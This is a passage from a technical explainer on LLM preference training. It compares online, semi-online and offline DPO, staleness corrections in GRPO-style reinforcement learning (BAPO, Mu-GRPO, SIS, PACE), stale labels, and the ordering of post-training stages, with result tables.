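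Experiments with more data would help further distinguish the two explanations. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online and offline training to vanish with enough pairs, because the data would then determine the policy directly. Coverage theory predicts that the gap will persist if the new pairs come from the same narrow source. The gap held steady at 10 to 12 points in their experiment, but this doesn't show which prediction is right, because even the full dataset may be far too small.

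None of these explanations implies that a learned reward model always helps. This matters because Tang and colleagues found that online training with a learned reward model beats offline training, while NVIDIA found the reverse. Zhang's tests with corrupted labels produced both outcomes in one set-up. The figures are average win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Labels flipped | DPO (%) | DP3O (%) | Iterative DPO (%) |
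|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, iterative DPO performs best. With 45% of the labels flipped, its policy gets worse in every round and ends up beating the starting model only 17% of the time. DP3O relies on an equally unreliable reward model and still does slightly better than DPO. The main difference is that iterative DPO searches for the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest, and so selects the reward model's mistakes, while DP3O applies the model only to responses already in the data. Coverage theory suggests the same risk, because its bound for online training multiplies the reward model's error by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

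This explains how both results can occur but only partly explains why NVIDIA's runs failed. NVIDIA's labels came directly from its true judge, and its dataset was about 25 times as large as Zhang's, so neither noise nor a shortage of pairs is an obvious cause. Its recorded responses came from the starting model, and in that case Swamy and colleagues also found no advantage for a first online round. That could explain why NVIDIA's runs would only tie with offline DPO, but not why they did much worse. The breadth of its prompts and its use of score sizes remain possible causes.

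Accuracy on held-out recorded pairs would not reveal such a failure, because the errors appear on responses that the policy has only just begun to produce. A developer can check for them after each round by having people compare a few hundred fresh responses and measuring how often the reward model's rankings match theirs.

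## How old the training data may be

Generating new responses before every update is expensive, and never generating any leaves the policy free to drift away from its data. DPO can also run anywhere between these extremes, depending on $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. The loop is the same for every value of $s$:

1. Copy the policy's current parameters to the generator.
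2. Have the generator write several responses to each prompt in the next $s$ batches.
3. Score the responses with a reward model or a checker, and pair a good response with a bad one for each prompt.
4. Take $s$ DPO steps on these pairs, then return to step 1.

Training refreshes the generator every $s$ updates. With $s=100$, the last batch before a refresh contains responses from a policy that is 99 updates old. Online DPO sets $s=1$, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places its complexity between that of offline DPO and that of PPO. Iterative DPO refreshes the generator after a full pass over the prompts, so 30,000 prompts in batches of 64 give $s\approx470$. Semi-online DPO usually refreshes it more often than that. Offline DPO goes through the loop of generating responses and training on them only once.

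A larger $s$ makes parallel generation easier and lets the developer choose when to score the responses. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a query rewriter for a video search service, moves the scoring to off-peak hours, when the relevance model that supplies the rewards serves fewer users. Mild shuffling had not lowered quality in the earlier shuffled-data test, which suggested that a moderate $s$ would do little harm.

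### Llama 3.1 8B at different refresh rates

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at several values of $s$. The mathematics runs used competition problems and a checker. The chat runs used an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.

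| Training | $s$ | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and AlpacaEval, and occasional refreshes recovered most or all of the rest. Standard errors are 1.0 to 1.6 points on both benchmarks, so the differences among the semi-online and online DPO runs are mostly noise. Refreshing every 5 steps did no better than refreshing every 10.

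In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO updated both the generator and the reference policy, while offline DPO kept the original reference. Updating the reference can matter a great deal by itself. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on its own responses scored 50 with a frozen reference, 68 with a new reference every 2,000 steps and 73 with a new one every 200. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows. A new reference resets the margin to zero, which restores the weight, and also lets the policy move further from the original model.

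In the chat runs, every DPO version kept the original reference, so changes to the reference cannot explain the 30-point gap. Fresh responses are the obvious explanation, though the small set of prompts may have widened the gap. Each prompt came up about 48 times over 1,500 steps of 32 prompts, which favours a method that generates new responses each time.

How large $s$ can be depends on the other settings. Refreshing every 100 steps worked for mathematics but was too unstable for chat, where 100 steps covered the whole prompt set three times and $\beta$ was 0.01 instead of 0.1. Training could be unstable even with fresh data. When Lanchantin and colleagues stopped refreshing the reference in online mathematics runs, responses tended to become extremely short and accuracy fell. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred responses didn't help, because those responses lost little probability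 in these runs, unlike in many offline runs.

### Checked answers and reward-model scores in one run

The same paper contains one of the few direct tests of training on two kinds of reward at once. Each batch of the mixed run combined mathematics problems, which a checker marked right or wrong, with chat prompts, whose responses a reward model scored. The batches had twice as many mathematics prompts as chat prompts because about half of the mathematics prompts produced only correct or only incorrect responses and so gave no pair. Turning both rewards into pairs prevents a reward model with a wide range of scores from outweighing a checker that returns 0 or 1.

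The table compares the mixed run with runs that used only one kind of reward and runs that used the different kinds one after the other. All used online DPO. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks here, so the AlpacaEval figures are not comparable with those above.

| Training data | Math500 (%) | AMC23 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
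| Mathematics | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score by 12 points. The mixed run avoided that loss and kept nearly all of the gain from mathematics training, and its two chat scores were 3 and 7 points higher than the chat run's. Part of the improvement in chat may come from extra data, because the mixed run had 50,000 chat prompts and the chat run had 1,000.

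When the rewards were used one after the other, their order made a large difference. Chat training after mathematics training erased the mathematics gain and left the model 14 points below its starting level. In the opposite order, the model kept most of the mathematics gain and improved its chat scores. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and code questions, where a checker is a better guide than a reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, since mathematics training alone added only 4 points on AlpacaEval.

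### Stale responses in reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO depend more heavily than DPO on fresh responses, because they estimate an average over what the current policy would say. If an older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ wrote the responses, the estimate needs a correction, the importance ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the old policy gave a token probability 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.3, the token's ratio is 1.5, so it counts 1.5 times as much. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response. That product is extremely noisy for long responses, as A-LoL showed, so GRPO weights each token by only its own ratio. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves that the resulting error is at most proportional to $e^D-1$, where $D=\sum_t|\log\rho_t|$. If the ratios of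 2,000 tokens each differ from 1 by 0.1%, $D$ is 2 and the factor is 6.4.

Clipping keeps this under control while the data are fresh. A token from a good response usually stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token from a bad response once its ratio drops below 0.8. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested these limits on responses up to 1,024 updates old. More and more tokens hit the limits, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned much faster at first but then collapsed.

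The collapse came from responses that the policy no longer generated. In online training, once the policy stops generating a bad response, the response is no longer sampled, so training stops pushing its probability down. A stored bad response can be reused after that point. Suppose the probability of its first token has dropped from 0.5 to 0.00005. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.0001, so the push on that token is tiny. But given that first token, the second may still be as likely as before, with a ratio close to 1, so GRPO keeps pushing it down at full strength. Multiplying by the first token's ratio would make that push 10,000 times weaker. Suppressing text that the policy no longer generates cannot improve its answers, but it does change parameters that the policy uses for everything else.

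Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by removing different tokens of bad responses from the loss. Removing only the tokens with tiny ratios did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens after the first tiny-ratio token did.

Bad responses can also dominate the loss by supplying most of the tokens. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened because the model fails often early in training and writes longer responses to hard problems. Fixed clipping makes the imbalance worse. A useful token with probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, whereas one with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit. The policy therefore strengthens what it already does and explores less, and this effect grew as the data became staler.

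At every update, BAPO (balanced policy optimisation) raises both limits in small steps until tokens from good responses supply at least 40% of the loss. The upper limit can rise from 1.2 to 3 and the lower from 0.6 to 0.9. Xi and colleagues created staleness by reusing each batch and by letting newer versions of the policy finish long responses. They report that BAPO beat GRPO at every level of staleness they tried. Averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 64.2% after GRPO and 66.7% after BAPO. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 81.3%, 81.7% and 83.5%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so BAPO's lead over GRPO is one or two problems out of 60.

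### Training on responses a thousand updates old

Tian and colleagues based a method, Mu-GRPO, on their diagnosis. It uses the wide clipping limits of 0 and 5 and drops an entire bad response if any of its tokens has a ratio below a threshold such as 0.0001. A run of 4,096 updates then needs four rounds of generation, so $s=1{,}024$, while standard GRPO refreshes the generator every 4 updates and needs 1,024 rounds. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. M2PO, an earlier method, masks tokens with extreme ratios.

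| Model | GRPO, $s=4$ (%) | GRPO, $s=1{,}024$ (%) | M2PO, $s=1{,}024$ (%) | Mu-GRPO, $s=1{,}024$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |

Plain GRPO lost 4 to 9 points with the staler training data. Mu-GRPO recovered the loss on four models but stayed 2.1 points short on Qwen3 8B, the largest. It cut training time on that model from 58 hours to 26, and the average speed-up across the five models was 1.5 times. In a programming test, Mu-GRPO reached 38.6% in 46 hours, while GRPO took 99 hours to reach 39.3%.

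Mu-GRPO is fully offline when it uses one round of generation and 4,096 updates, because the starting model writes all the responses. On Qwen2.5-Math, this version scored 45.7%, compared with 46.1% for two rounds, 48.0% for four and 47.3% for eight. Reinforcement learning on entirely old responses came within about two points of standard GRPO. The comparison somewhat favors stale data, because Tian and colleagues evaluated each run every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks. A late decline therefore doesn't lower a run's reported score, but a developer without such a test would have to guess when to stop training.

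### Removing the correction from some tokens

Li and colleagues propose selective importance sampling (SIS) to make the ratios less noisy. For each stored token, SIS finds the largest ratio $M$ among the old policy's ten most probable tokens and accepts the stored token with probability $\rho_t/M$. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, and a rejected one keeps its ratio.

Suppose the old policy gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so SIS always accepts the first token and accepts the second a quarter of the time. The first token then makes up 80% of accepted tokens, as it would under the current policy. The paper concludes that giving accepted tokens a weight of 1 introduces no bias. But the update also includes the rejected tokens, which are no longer a representative sample. On average, the first token gets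 a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.275, where an exact correction would give 0.8 and 0.2. SIS therefore reduces noise but introduces some bias.

The error bound alone does not show whether the exchange is worthwhile. Setting every ratio to 1 would reduce $D$ to zero, but the run that did this scored lowest in the paper's comparison, averaging 47.3% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for GRPO and 52.6% for GRPO with SIS. SIS also raised the score of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, from 51.2% to 55.1%. These runs used Qwen3-8B-Base. In tests with 4, 8 or 16 updates on each set of responses, accuracy fell as more updates made the data staler, with or without SIS, but it was higher with SIS at every level.

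### Responses that wait in a queue

Many reinforcement learning systems now run generation and training at the same time on separate processors. In these asynchronous systems, staleness varies from one response to the next. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide it into the updates that happen while the model is generating a response and those that happen while the finished response waits for the trainer. They first varied the maximum staleness allowed for training responses. Higher limits slowed early learning on Qwen3-8B, and a limit of 8 updates slowed it most.

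If the generator outpaces the trainer, the queue grows and every response in it gets older. The paper's method, PACE, discards the surplus. With 150 finished responses and a target of 100, it aims to reject a third, starting with those that have waited longest. It adds the updates made while a response was being written to that wait if the policy's probabilities for the response's opening have changed a lot. Long answers to hard problems can therefore stay in the data if the policy would still begin them in much the same way.

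| Task and model | Synchronous (%) | Asynchronous (%) | M2PO (%) | PACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics with code execution, Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 29.2 | 39.1 | 47.9 |

An update took 97 seconds in the synchronous system, 26 in the asynchronous one and 28 with PACE. Ranking responses without regard to their waiting time gave 36.2% on the first task, no better than keeping every response, so waiting in the queue caused most of the loss there. Another solution is to keep the generator up to date. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) used a system that sends new parameters to the generator partway through a response.

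A lag of 8 updates does harm here, although Mu-GRPO works with a lag of 1,024. One reason for the difference is that the PACE scores come from the first 300 updates, when any delay in learning is visible, while Mu-GRPO ran for 4,096. The algorithms also differ. Plain GRPO with the usual clipping lost as much at a lag of 1,024 updates as the unfiltered asynchronous system lost on the first task. When Tian and colleagues ran Mu-GRPO asynchronously with a lag of up to 1,024, it scored 47.7%, against 47.9% for GRPO with a lag of up to 4. The number of updates is also only a crude measure of how far the policy has moved, which depends on the learning rate and batch size too. A staleness limit from one system is therefore a poor guide for another.

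### Old responses and old labels

These corrections all adjust for the probability of a response but leave its label unchanged. Suppose a user gave a thumbs-up to an answer about a tax rate that has since changed. If the policy is as likely to give that answer now as it was then, the importance ratio is 1, and the update reinforces a wrong answer without any correction. Labels also go out of date when a company changes its rules on medical advice or when users come to prefer shorter replies.

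Responses can be older or newer than their labels. Online RLHF may score new responses using old human judgements, and a developer can also rescore old responses under a new standard. *CoRe* replaced a text-only relevance model with one that also handles other media, and had to regenerate only the preference data for the next phase. Relabelling costs little when a program supplies the labels. With human labels, a developer has to pay people to judge a sample again and check how often their judgements differ from the original labels.

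Old labels can do more damage than random errors. Random errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a change in rules or tastes makes all the affected labels wrong in the same direction, and collecting more records from the same period reinforces the mistake. In the staleness experiments above, training tolerated old responses, but this is little evidence that it would tolerate old preferences. Most of the experiments used mathematics problems, whose correct answers do not change, and the chat runs scored every response with the same fixed reward model.

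### Offline preferences and online reinforcement learning in open models

Developers who combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually do the fine-tuning first, since reinforcement learning needs a model that already produces some answers worth rewarding. According to Zhao and colleagues, responses from outside can show a model behaviour that it would rarely produce by itself, while training on its own responses corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

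*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to training agents, recommends supervised fine-tuning, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses one ratio for the whole response. Reinforcement learning comes last because it costs the most and breaks most easily. DPO comes before it to establish tone and safety, which reinforcement learning might otherwise degrade in exchange for a few more completed tasks. This protection depends on keeping the policy close to the DPO model during the last stage. A KL penalty can do that, but neither the Mu-GRPO nor the PACE experiments used one.

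Several open models of 2026 skip offline preference training before reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning directly after supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model, because a program can check the answers to every prompt in its data and a reward model would add noise. Pardinas and colleagues chose a 15-billion-parameter ServiceNow model without earlier preference training so that they could attribute changes in behaviour to reinforcement learning. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), reinforcement learning also starts from the fine-tuned model. Its developers compare offline DPO, online DPO, reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning followed by online DPO.

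Others put preferences last. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, almost entirely on problems with checkable answers, followed by a short stage of RLHF for chat. The stated aim was to build capability from reliable signals before applying preference rewards. This order can harm earlier skills, as in the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, where chat training after mathematics training lowered Math500 accuracy from 58.7% to 33.3%. Keeping the last stage short, as for ZAYA1, limits the damage, and mixing in some checked problems should also help.

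The same choice arises within reinforcement learning. Pardinas and colleagues note that Nemotron-Cascade and GLM train on one domain after another, while Olmo 3 and Kimi K2 train on several together. Separate stages are simpler to tune, but a later stage can erase what the model learned in an earlier one.

These reports give reasons for the order of their training stages but seldom include a controlled test of it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage inherits the effects of the one before, so a single sequence cannot show what each contributed. Its design includes both orders of DPO and GRPO.

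Staleness is another reason to run offline DPO early, if at all. Preference pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model match the policy most closely right after fine-tuning, and a long run of reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. A developer who wants a preference stage after that run should generate new pairs from the current policy, as online DPO does.
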